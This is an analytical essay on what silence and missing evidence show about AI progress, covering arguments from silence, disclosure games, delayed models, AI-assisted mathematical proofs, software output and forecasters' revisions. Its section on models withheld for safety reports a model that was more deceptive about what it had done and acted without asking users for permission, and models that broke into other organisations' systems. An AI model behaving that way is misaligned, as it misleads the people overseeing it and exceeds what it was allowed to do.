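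In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) found the same combination. They wrote 1,145 requests that were impossible to carry out, such as using a slotted spoon to carry water, and added numbers that invited calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models, but it recognised the problem and declined in only 54.8% of cases. Models often knew the missing fact when later asked about it without the distracting task. Wu and colleagues had kept the questions that made a strong model fail, so the 54.8% figure is weak evidence of how often Claude makes such mistakes in ordinary use.

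Even a general weakness may not show that AI progress is slow. That depends on whether the weakness shrinks from one generation of models to the next and how much other work it affects. Charlie Meyer, who reproduced the blueberry error in *The GPT-5 Launch Was Concerning*, thinks it would be stupid to conclude from it that AGI is never coming, but he admits that it raises doubts.

### Questions fixed in advance

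In *My Bet* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander described a recurring cycle in which a critic, usually Gary Marcus, finds trivial tasks that a new model fails, a later model does them, and critics find slightly harder ones. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports an example, in which GPT-4 solved 15 problems that GPT-3 had failed.

Testing a new model on questions that an older one failed can exaggerate progress. Suppose two models each get 80% of questions right, and their errors are independent. On 15 questions that the first model failed, the second will get about 12 right and seem much better, even though it isn't. It would get all 15 right only 3.5% of the time, so GPT-4's perfect score probably reflected a real improvement, unless the published problems had entered its training data.

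Alexander avoided part of this problem by fixing his questions in advance. In June 2022, DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, could not follow instructions that combined several objects. A reader, Vitor, thought that truly solving this would take something close to general intelligence. Alexander bet him $100 that by June 2025 an image model would correctly produce at least three of five scenes, including an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. A scene would count if at least one of ten attempts was correct in every detail, and Gwern would settle disagreements.

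Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives the results.

| Date | Model | Scenes correct | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing that he had won |

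Independent judges soon proved useful. In September 2022, Alexander announced that he had won because he counted three correct scenes. Readers protested, so the data-labelling company Surge AI asked its own staff, who accepted only one. Forecasters were also too optimistic. The Metaculus community gave a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Surge AI's judge in 2023 (*In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality*, 2022), but none did.

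A fairly unreliable model could have passed under the bet's rules, because it needed only one correct image in ten attempts for three of the five scenes. A model that draws each scene correctly one time in ten has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of at least one success in ten attempts, and so a 77% chance of managing three or more scenes. Alexander says GPT-4o did better than the rules required, getting all five scenes right on the first try.

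*Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* argues that image models had not mastered this kind of task, though Marcus accepts that Alexander won his bet. The five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. Marcus asked GPT-4o for five new characters on a stage, including a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed all four times. Alexander also reports that it failed a harder prompt of his own. Marcus chose his examples because they failed, but he says he found half a dozen in less than an hour. That suggests failures were common on prompts of this kind, though the number of prompts he tried would be better evidence.

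A better test would use new questions that neither side chose for their results, keep them secret until the test, and count every answer. Suppose an observer wants to know whether a model fails 2% or 10% of the time, and it fails 4 of 50 such questions. The likelihood ratio in favour of the higher rate is about 1.6 if she hears only that the model failed at least once, but about 12 if she hears that it failed exactly 4 out of 50.

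As another safeguard, Li and colleagues ask each question in two versions. A model that always says "drive" will pass the car wash question, so they also test cases where the hidden condition does not apply, such as walking to the car wash to buy a gift card. On the questions that people had checked, Claude Opus 4.6 almost never missed a condition, but in 18% of its answers it acted as if one applied when it didn't. The people who checked the questions made the same mistake about 10% of the time.

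Marcus predicts that counterexamples like his will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. If "easy" means that someone on the internet can find a few, he will probably be right even if models improve enormously. The prediction would be more informative if he said how many failures he expected from a set number of secret prompts, each run ten times.

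## How much silence can show

In an argument from silence, people infer that something did not happen because they would have expected a report if it had, and there was none. Silence about an AI breakthrough is therefore informative only if people would probably have heard the news. For the same reason, a week without a viral failure from a widely used AI model should impress people, because they were almost certain to see one.

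Let d be the probability of a report if the event happened, and f the probability of a false report if it did not. The likelihood ratio of silence is

(1 − d)/(1 − f)

and when false reports are rare, this is close to 1 − d. The blog post *Absence of Evidence* gives the example of unicorns. People have explored most of the world's land, so if unicorns existed, there is perhaps a 99% chance that someone would have found them. The lack of any unicorns therefore lowers the odds that they exist by a factor of 100.

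Absence of evidence can be evidence of absence, despite the popular saying that it is not. Brown and Key (2019), in *You look but do not find*, accept the saying as a warning against hasty conclusions but not as a general rule. A person who looks for her keys on a bookshelf and sees only books has good reason to think they are not there. Brown and Key say that finding no evidence counts against a hypothesis when we could reasonably expect to find some if it were true, and when our method of looking is sound.

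Brewer (2024), in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that scientists who study the Earth's distant past draw conclusions from missing evidence even though they usually had little hope of finding any. The formula allows this, but each absence is then very weak evidence. If a search had a 5% chance of success, its failure lowers the odds by only 5%, and halving them takes 14 independent failures.

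### Whether the news would have reached anyone

The philosopher Timothy McGrew breaks the probability of a report into three probabilities: that the author would have noticed the event if it happened, that he would have recorded it if he noticed it, and that his record would have survived and become known to historians. Multiplying them gives an estimate of d. The estimate is strictly a minimum, since historians might have learned of the event in some other way.

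Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* shows how quickly the product d shrinks as the three probabilities fall. If each is 90%, d is 73%, and silence raises the belief that the event did not happen from 50% to 79%. If each is 67%, d is 30%, and silence raises that belief from 50% to only 59%.

Milstead applies the method to an argument by the Victorian writer Walter Cassels that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John. Papias's own work is lost, so Cassels relied on the later historian Eusebius, who does not mention any reference to them by Papias. The argument needs six steps, because both Papias and Eusebius had to notice the Gospels' standing and record it, and both records had to survive. With a 95% chance at each step, the silence would raise a 50% belief that Papias did not know the Gospels to 79%. With a 60% chance at each step, the belief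 would rise only to about 51%.

News from inside an AI company can depend on a similar chain. An employee has to notice a result and tell a reporter, who has to believe it and publish it. Even if each step is fairly likely, the whole chain may not be.

Sanford Goldberg, another philosopher, studied the everyday inference in the title of his chapter *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* explains the five conditions that he had set out in a book the year before:

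- A source exists that tends to report on matters of this kind.
- The source reliably uncovers and publishes them.
- Enough time has passed for it to do so.
- The person has not come across such a report.
- She would have come across one if the source had published it.

Suppose a woman in Manhattan overhears a colleague say that Canada has declared war on the United States. She can dismiss the claim because the major newspapers would certainly cover it, and she has seen nothing about it in them. The article contrasts her with a white factory worker in Detroit in the 1980s. He dismisses a colleague's claim that the police keep stopping Black drivers for no good reason, because he hasn't read about it in his newspaper. His reasoning looks the same as hers, but the second condition fails because racial injustice kept his newspaper from covering such things reliably.

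The news may also have to pass through several organisations. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, agree with the philosopher Axel Gelfert that it must spread beyond whoever first discovers it, for example from a reporter to a global news agency and then to a national one.

Levy (2026) points out in *Social Epistemic Warrant?* that the inference from silence fails for minor or obscure matters. If a video claims that scientists have slightly revised their estimate of how much the climate warms when carbon dioxide doubles, a viewer can't dismiss it just because newspapers haven't reported it, since they probably wouldn't report such a small change. For the same reason, their silence is weak evidence that nobody has found a better way to train AI models. It is strong evidence that no AI system has cured a common cancer, because newspapers would report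 that.

Goldberg's conditions describe when a person can know something from silence. McGrew's method also works when silence only lets a person adjust an estimate. Someone who doubts one of Goldberg's conditions can give it a probability and include it in the product.

### Whether the owner would announce a breakthrough

Often only the company that made a breakthrough can report it. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that a company has made one, and a 90% chance that it would have announced it by now if it had. She also assumes that the company would not announce a breakthrough it had not made.

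The probability that the company has a breakthrough and stays silent is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. The probability that it has none, and so stays silent, is 0.6. After hearing nothing, she should lower her estimate from 40% to 0.04/0.64, or about 6%. The table shows how much this result depends on how likely the company is to announce a breakthrough.

| Chance it would announce a breakthrough | Overall chance of an announcement | Her estimate after silence |
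|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36% | 6% |
| 60% | 24% | 21% |
| 30% | 12% | 32% |
| 0% | 0% | 40% |

In the first row, she gave an announcement a 36% chance, so she learns a lot from the silence. In the last row, the company never announces anything, so its silence teaches her nothing. The estimates balance in every row, as the theorem requires.

The forecaster may not know how open the company is. Suppose she thinks it is equally likely to be open, with a 90% chance of announcing a breakthrough if it has one, or secretive, with a 30% chance. The average is 60%, so silence lowers her estimate of a breakthrough from 40% to 21%. It also raises her probability that the company is secretive from 50% to 58%. She can therefore partly explain the silence by secrecy, but she still has to lower her estimate by almost half. If she decides only after the silence that the company was surely secretive, she will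 lower her estimate only to 32%.

A short silence is only weak evidence that a company has not made a breakthrough. Even an open company might have only a 10% chance of announcing a breakthrough within a month of making it, because its staff need to check the result. In that case, an observer who thought there was a 40% chance that the company had just made one should lower her estimate only to 37.5% after a silent month.

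*The Epistemic Weight of Silence* suggests that a source's silence is often revealing when the source wants people to believe something but has to be accurate. For example, a company seeking investors wants them to think it has made a breakthrough. If it would be caught and punished for a false claim, its silence is a sign that it has no breakthrough to announce. Its silence is less informative if it wants to hide its methods from competitors or avoid alarming the government.

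### When silence is bad news

Economists have studied what people should conclude when someone withholds information that she could prove. Suppose a sender draws a card numbered from 1 to 5, with each number equally likely. She can show it to a receiver or keep it hidden, but she can't lie about it. The receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for an accurate guess, and the sender earns more for a high one.

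If no sender showed her card, the receiver would guess 3, the average. Senders with a 4 or 5 would do better to show theirs. A hidden card would then be a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so a sender with a 3 should show hers too. That leaves 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so a sender with a 2 should also show hers. The receiver should therefore treat any hidden card as a 1.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of this result in 1981. It means that a sceptical audience can force almost everyone to disclose what they know by treating silence as the worst possible news. But the result depends on the strong assumptions that disclosure is free and truthful, and that the audience knows the sender has something to disclose.

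Ronald Dye showed in 1985 what happens without the last assumption. Suppose the sender has a 50% chance of never receiving a card, and can't prove it if she doesn't get one. The receiver should then guess about 2.6 after silence. Senders with a 1 or 2 stay silent, since the receiver can't tell them apart from senders with no card, while those with a 3 or more show theirs. If the chance of having no card is only 10%, the best guess after silence falls to about 1.7, and only senders with a 1 stay silent.

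If observers know that an AI company has finished testing a new model, its failure to publish the scores should worry them more than silence from a company that may not have trained a model at all. Even then, they should not assume the worst if publishing would harm the company, for instance by showing competitors which methods work.

In practice, people are often too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory experiments with a simple game between receivers and senders who had private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable, so disclosure was less complete than Grossman and Milgrom's result predicts. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information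 unless they got repeated feedback.

The card game shows why senders can benefit from this. If receivers guess 2.5 after silence, a sender with a 2 gains by hiding it. The hidden cards are then 1s and 2s, with an average of 1.5, so the receivers' guesses are one point too high. Receivers could correct this if they saw the hidden cards after each round. People who follow AI companies seldom learn what a company chose not to publish, so they are more like receivers without feedback, though those who study companies for a living may be more suspicious than laboratory participants.

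### Waiting for something that has not arrived

A long silence is stronger evidence than a short one, but how much stronger depends on how soon people expected the news. Suppose a forecaster is waiting for a particular breakthrough that everyone would hear about immediately. She gives equal probability to a fast hypothesis, with an arrival rate of 0.5 a year, and a slow one, with a rate of 0.05 a year. The average waits are 2 years and 20 years. If the breakthrough is equally likely to come at any moment until it arrives, the probability of waiting t years without it is

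e^(−rt)

where r is the yearly rate.

| Years of silence | Probability if fast | Probability if slow | Her estimate for the fast hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 95% | 39% |
| 2 | 37% | 90% | 29% |
| 5 | 8% | 78% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 61% | 1% |

Each year without the breakthrough multiplies the odds of the fast hypothesis by about 0.64. If its probability starts at 50%, it falls to 39% after one such year and 29% after two. No single year proves much, but a forecaster who dismisses every year as too short to matter will still be at 50% after ten years, when she should be at 1%.

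Before the first year began, she should have put the chance of the breakthrough arriving that year at 22%. If it had arrived, her estimate for the fast hypothesis would have risen to 89%.

These figures assume that nobody would keep the breakthrough secret. If there were a 30% chance that its owner would ever announce it, and any announcement came immediately, a silent year would lower the probability of the fast hypothesis only to 47%.

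She might also consider that the breakthrough may never come. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2017) notes that people can take an absence to mean either that an event is possible but has not happened yet or that it never happens. Suppose she starts with a 20% chance that the breakthrough never comes and spreads the other 80% evenly over the next ten years. After five years without a breakthrough, half of that 80% is gone, so the chance that it never comes should rise to 0.2/0.6, or 33%.

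### Why forecast dates move later

Many forecasters give a median date, by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened. If time passes without the event, this date should usually move later, even without other bad news.

Suppose a forecaster is certain that something will happen within ten years and thinks every moment in that period is equally likely. Her median is five years from the start. If the first year passes without it happening, she rules out only that year. The remaining nine years are still equally likely, so her median moves to five and a half years from the start.

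The table compares her with two other forecasters. One is certain of a constant arrival rate that gives the same first median, five years. The other is unsure whether the rate is 0.5 or 0.05, as in the earlier example. All medians are in years from the start of the wait.

| What the forecaster believes | Median at the start | After one silent year | After two | Chance of arrival in the coming year (at the start, after one year, after two) |
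|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely at any time within ten years | 5.0 years | 5.5 years | 6.0 years | 10%, 11%, 12.5% |
| One constant rate | 5.0 years | 6.0 years | 7.0 years | 13%, 13%, 13% |
| Fast or slow rate | 3.6 years | 6.2 years | 9.3 years | 22%, 18%, 15% |

All three medians move later, but only the third forecaster now thinks the event is less likely in the coming year. The first thinks it is more likely, because the event must happen in the time that remains. The second always expects to wait another five years. Her changing dates follow from her beliefs, though to an outsider she may look like she is endlessly postponing her prediction. She can fairly be criticized for being certain of the rate, since many years without the event would be evidence for a lower one.

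The third forecaster's median moves by 2.6 years after a year in which she learns only that the breakthrough did not arrive. One of those years is the year that has passed. The other 1.6 years come from her growing belief in the slow hypothesis, a real change of mind that she could have worked out in advance.

These predictable delays don't violate the rule that expected evidence must balance, because the rule applies to averages, while medians can behave differently. The first forecaster's average arrival date is also five years from the start. She sees a 10% chance that the event happens in the first year, after half a year on average, and a 90% chance that it doesn't, which moves her average date to five and a half years from the start. The weighted average is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 5.5 = 5 years.

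To tell whether a forecaster has become more pessimistic, an outsider should compare her new date with the date her old beliefs would imply now. If the first forecaster's median moves from 5 to 7 years away after one silent year, the passage of time explains half a year of the increase, and the other year and a half needs another explanation. If she keeps her median at 5 years, she has become more optimistic and should be able to name the good news that changed her mind. The outsider needs her full range of dates, because the median alone doesn't show how far it should move.

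### Investors waiting for mergers

Financial markets give a rare chance to measure whether people learn enough from the passage of time. *No News Is News* (Giglio and Shue, 2013) studied more than 5,000 company mergers from 1970 to 2010. After a merger is announced, investors usually wait several months to a year to learn whether it will go through. The study left out offers with a known expiry date, because investors would easily see that time was running out.

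Giglio and Shue estimated the chance that a pending merger would be completed in each week. This chance rose from zero just after the announcement to a peak around week 25, then fell back to zero after a year. The chance that the companies would withdraw hardly changed from week to week. In a 2012 draft, they note that once six months have passed, the probability that a merger will ever go through falls rapidly.

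Average returns followed this pattern, which suggests that investors did not take full account of it. If they had, share prices would already have reflected it, and average returns would not have depended on how many weeks had passed. For mergers paid for in cash, returns averaged 0.2% a week in the first few weeks and more than 0.4% around week 25, then declined sharply. Investors seem to have underestimated the chance of completion when it was high and overestimated it when it was low. According to Giglio and Shue's model, the beliefs implied by prices varied about 25% less over time than the true chances did.

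Investors were too pessimistic around week 25 and too optimistic near the end of the year, so wishful thinking would not easily explain their errors. Giglio and Shue suggest that the passage of time attracts less attention than explicit news. They tested several other explanations, including higher risk and difficulty in trading at certain times, and found that none accounted for the pattern.

The mistake had a sizeable effect on returns. After adjustment for standard risk measures, investing only in the weeks when completion was most likely earned 0.64% a month on cash mergers and 1.46% on mergers paid for in shares. Investing only in the least likely weeks earned −0.06% and 0.17% respectively. Trading costs and limits on the size of investments pushed these returns towards zero, but a significant difference between the two strategies remained. The lower returns help to explain why professional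 investors had not removed the pattern.

Even so, the model implies that investors accounted for most of the information in the passage of time. They had thousands of earlier mergers to learn from, and every merger they followed ended in completion or withdrawal. People waiting for an AI breakthrough have far fewer past cases, and they may never learn whether a company had one and kept it secret. They could underreact to silence more than investors do, or overreact because they expected the news too soon, and the merger data can't show which.

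## Models, discoveries and software that did not appear

After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, some people expected a company to turn language models into mass-market chatbots. In a 2025 online discussion of AI timelines, one participant recalled that by mid-2022 several smart acquaintances had noticed that no company had done so and wondered whether progress was stalling. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

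Two years without such a product had been weak evidence, because even someone who expected them to arrive at a rate of 0.5 a year should have expected a 37% chance of seeing none in that time. The technology had also improved. Obsolete reports that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could follow instructions, came out in January 2022, and that by the time OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the company already had a far more capable model that it had not released.

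### Missing models

Anthropic had planned to release Claude 3.5 Opus, its largest model of that generation, in 2024. That November, heise's *The end of scaling* reported that the company had postponed the model indefinitely and no longer mentioned it when announcing others. Bloomberg's sources thought its gains were too small for its size and cost. In December, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported instead that the finished model performed well and that Anthropic had used it to help train the cheaper Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that the company had not used a larger model to train 3.5 Sonnet, though he may have meant only the original version and not the improved one from October 2024.

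If SemiAnalysis was right, the missing release shows only that Anthropic thought it had a better use for a large model than selling it. If Bloomberg's sources were right, it is evidence that making models larger brought weak returns, but anyone who had read Bloomberg's November story already had that evidence. The wait was also fairly short, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

Reuters reported in February 2025 that DeepSeek had planned to release R2, the successor to R1, by early May, but the model did not appear by then. According to the *Financial Times*, as cited by Obsolete, the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train R2 on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. The chips reportedly proved inadequate, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's. If that fully explains the delay, it is evidence about Chinese chips and tells us little about whether R1's training methods had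 stopped working. In August, DeepSeek released V3.1, which could answer with or without long reasoning, so R1's successor may have arrived under a different name.

Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth is better evidence of technical trouble. Meta previewed it in April 2025, while still training it, and claimed it beat several leading models on science and mathematics tests. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta had postponed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Meta later moved on to a new series of models called Muse without releasing Behemoth.

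One company's failure is weak evidence about the field. Suppose six companies each have a 15% chance of abandoning or badly delaying an important model in a given year, even when progress is healthy. If these failures are independent, there is a 62% chance (1 − 0.85^6) that at least one company will have one. An observer who hears about one missing model should therefore ask how many others arrived on time.

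### Missing discoveries

In 2023, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, asked Amodei why language models had made no discoveries even though they had memorised a huge amount of human knowledge. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who knew so much would notice connections that specialists had missed, perhaps leading to a medical cure.

The lack of announced discoveries was good evidence about the models of 2023, because their developers would have been eager to announce one. It was weaker evidence about later models, because the 2023 models could not work on a problem for long and few people had used them to look for discoveries. A cure would also need years of trials before anyone could be confident that it worked.

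The discoveries began to appear in 2026, mostly in mathematics, where a computer can check the work. By July, an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. In October, OpenAI published more than 300 mathematical results that it says an internal model produced, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*. Many had computer-checked proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

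On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every logical step. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

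A computer check could still mislead people if the code proved a different statement, hid an unproved assumption or exploited a bug in the kernel. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports testing for all three and finding no errors. He compared the formal statements with the ordinary ones, compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and ran a second, independently written kernel. A bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to appear in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

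People do not yet understand the proof well. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide for human readers, but it still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards its million-dollar prize for a solution. These conditions apply to the prize and do not affect the result of the computer checks.

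In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) contrasts the Lean-checked proof with a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by a human author. Another mathematician posted the draft on the day of Alpöge's announcement, and within hours readers using AI models reported problems in it. Claims to have proved famous conjectures are usually wrong, so the Lean certificate should count as much stronger evidence than the announcement.

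The proof answers much of Patel's question. Number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which is the kind of broad knowledge Patel thought models should be able to combine. But Alpöge, an expert, guided Claude for at least several weeks, although he wrote that it "far outpaced" him near the end. OpenAI's October results are closer to unaided discovery, since most came from a single prompt. Neither the proof nor those results are direct evidence that models can find medical cures. Results in medicine should also take longer to appear, because even a good idea for a drug takes years to test.

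The Riemann proof also shows that a few days of silence can be weak evidence that nothing has been discovered. Alpöge found the proof late on 15 November, but Anthropic was about to list on the stock market, so he asked Amodei whether he could announce it. Anthropic listed on 19 November, and the announcement came the next day. Anyone who argued on 18 November that Claude could not have proved the hypothesis because they would have heard about it would have been wrong.

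### Silence about a rumour

Four days after the announcement, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that he had heard that OpenAI or Anthropic might have found a fast way to factor large numbers on ordinary computers. RSA, a widely used form of encryption, relies on such factoring being hard. Aaronson was "virtually certain" that the companies had at least one important result relevant to codebreaking, but he was much less sure what it was. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reported on 30 November that neither company had commented. It also cited a cryptographer who called a forthcoming Anthropic paper very significant but no threat to RSA.

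Once the rumour was public, a company's silence also meant that it had not denied it. Suppose an observer who has heard the rumour thinks there is a 5% chance that a company can break RSA. She thinks the company would decline to comment 95% of the time if it could, and 70% of the time if it could not, since companies often ignore rumours. Its silence then raises her estimate to 6.7%, while a denial would have lowered it to 0.9%. Silence changes her estimate only slightly because she expected it in either case.

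Some people also took the delays to new models as a sign that the companies were hiding the breakthrough. *OpenAI、Anthropic 傳突破 RSA 加密技術 全球網絡安全或受威脅 新模型延遲推出惹猜測* (2026), from the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk, covered this speculation and noted that no public evidence linked the delays to the rumour. OpenAI had said on 18 November, six days before Aaronson's comment, that it would postpone models when it needed more evidence that they were safe, so it did not invent this explanation in response to him.

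### Missing software

Some people looked for the effects of AI rather than the models themselves. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, according to Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025). When the six months were up, the programmer Mike Judge argued in *Where's the Shovelware?* (2025) that if so many developers had become extraordinarily productive, there should be a flood of new apps, websites and games. Many of these would be "shovelware", meaning low-quality software produced in bulk. He gathered statistics on software releases and found no such flood.

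Judge had also tested how AI affected his own speed, after METR's experiment found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. For six weeks he tossed a coin to decide whether to use AI on each task. According to a summary of his post, *Where's the shovelware?*, he was 21% slower with AI at the median. The difference was not statistically significant, and he calculated that he would need another four months of data to reach significance.

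Judge's release figures are strong evidence against the boldest claims about AI's effect on productivity, but weak evidence against modest ones. If a quarter of developers use AI and it makes them ten times as productive, total output should more than triple, which would be obvious on a chart. If it makes them 20% more productive, total output should rise by 5%, which would be easy to miss. Judge went further, concluding that "these tools don't work," as quoted by LWN (2025), a news site for programmers.

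Another objection, from Searls (2025) in *I've got your shovelware right here*, is that much of the data stopped around March or April 2025, just when he thinks the tools became useful. A developer who started an app with them that spring might not have released it before the data ended.

Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that in October 2025 most people found AI agents too unreliable to use. A series of interviews by Patel had also spread the view that AI could not do significant jobs without a major advance, such as the ability to keep learning after training. Then Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and over December tens of thousands of programmers found that they could leave substantial projects to it. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made progress on the supposed obstacles, so coding agents had become useful without the advance that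 was thought necessary.

More software did appear later. In February 2026, Jerod Santo's *The shovelware cometh* returned to Judge's question, which Santo had found compelling but not convincing the previous September. One reader, Walker, called the rise "quite a hockey stick" in *thought 922*. The delay did not surprise him, since people needed time to learn the tools. He also wondered how many builders were too embarrassed to post their work on Show HN, a forum where programmers present their projects. The number of posts there may therefore understate how much people are building, and it does not show whether anyone uses what they build.

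In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liu Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. At the upper figure, 2.8 times as much coding activity produced 1.3 times as many releases, so each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before.

A gap of this kind can appear even if the tools work well, because writing code is only part of making software. Suppose coding takes up 36% of the work on a release and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, while design, testing and decisions about what to build take as long as before. The total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77% of what it was, which allows about 30% more releases. Another possible explanation is that some of the extra activity is code that developers throw away.

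The flat downloads support a narrower version of Judge's argument. People have limited time for new apps, so more releases need not mean more use, but a large increase in useful software should eventually show up outside the code, for example in revenue. Wiblin reports that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $47 billion by May 2026, and he considers the claim that AI is useless effectively refuted. Revenue is evidence that customers expect to benefit, but weaker evidence of how much they have produced. Amodei's prediction also looks too early. By mid-2026, more than a year after he made it, Anthropic said Claude wrote 80% of its code, and other companies may well have been further behind.

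### Models that companies withhold for safety

When an expected model failed to appear in 2024 or 2025, observers had good reason to suspect that it was disappointing or too expensive to run. By the autumn of 2026, safety concerns were another likely reason. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but held it back on 28 September. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but that it was more deceptive about what it had done and pressed ahead without asking users for permission. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

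On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, which are programs that detect dangerous requests. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its controls, and had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) treats the six weeks as a release delay, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* makes clear that the company moved training from November to January.

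The forecaster who gives fast AI progress a 25% chance can illustrate how this changes the evidence from a missing release. In both 2024 and 2026, she thinks a model has a 10% chance of being too weak to release if progress is fast and a 35% chance if it is not. In 2024 she also thinks there is a 2% chance that the company will withhold the model for safety if progress is fast and a 1% chance if it is not. By late 2026 she has raised the chances of withholding to 30% and 15%. Withholding is more likely if progress is fast because more capable models are harder to control.

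| What she learns | Probability if progress is fast | Probability if it is not | Her estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model is missing in 2024 | 12% | 36% | 10% |
| A model is missing in late 2026 | 40% | 50% | 21% |
| It is missing because it was too weak | 10% | 35% | 9% |
| It is missing for safety reasons | 30% | 15% | 40% |

The same silence that lowered her estimate by 15 points in 2024 lowers it by only 4 in 2026. If she is sure that the model was withheld for safety reasons, its absence even raises her estimate.

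She can seldom be sure that safety is the real reason, because a company with a weak model might prefer to call it dangerous. If companies cited safety for every real safety delay and for one in five of their weak models, hearing that reason would raise her estimate to 33% instead of 40%.

There are reasons to believe the companies in these cases. OpenAI admitted to specific faults in its model, which was unlikely to impress customers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google between July and September that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. More than two dozen people also told Axios, according to unwire.hk, that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic feared the models were improving faster than the means of controlling them. But the claim that GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than earlier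 models comes from OpenAI itself, and outsiders cannot test it because they have no access to the model.

Anthropic was also still releasing updates to its best existing models, Mythos and Fable, so some public evidence of progress continued to appear during its pause. A company may also use a model in its own research long before selling it. Obsolete argues that a company whose AI could automate AI research would have a strong incentive to keep this secret and use it to extend its lead. Anthropic now plans to wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable successors, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. That wait would delay the model's use in research only slightly.

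Unlike delays to release, delays to training slow progress, at least at the company affected. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a six-week delay leaves the company's models with a time horizon about 23% shorter in the meantime than they would otherwise have had. METR's estimates for single models are so uncertain that outsiders could easily miss the slowdown. If they did detect it, they would be wrong to blame a technical limit.

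## How forecasters and markets moved

In January 2025, Ryan Greenblatt thought there was about a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. After GPT-5 came out he lowered this to about 15%, and in April 2026 he raised it to "a bit below 30%". His forecasts let us compare how one person responded to disappointment and to surprise, which is rarely possible because few people publish a probability for the same event three times.

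The comparison is easier in odds, because a likelihood ratio multiplies odds.

| Date | Probability | Odds | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 25% | 0.33 | |
| August 2025 | 15% | 0.18 | × 0.53 |
| April 2026, headline figure | Just under 30% | About 0.41 | × 2.3 |
| April 2026, same definition as before | About 26% | 0.35 | × 2.0 |

The last two rows differ because Greenblatt had switched to a slightly weaker milestone. In a footnote on Redwood Research's blog, he gives 30% for the point at which an AI company would be better off firing its human researchers than going back to the AI of 2020. He gives perhaps 26% for full automation, where firing them would slow the work by only about 5%. On the original definition, his odds roughly halved and then returned to where they had started.

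### Greenblatt's reasons

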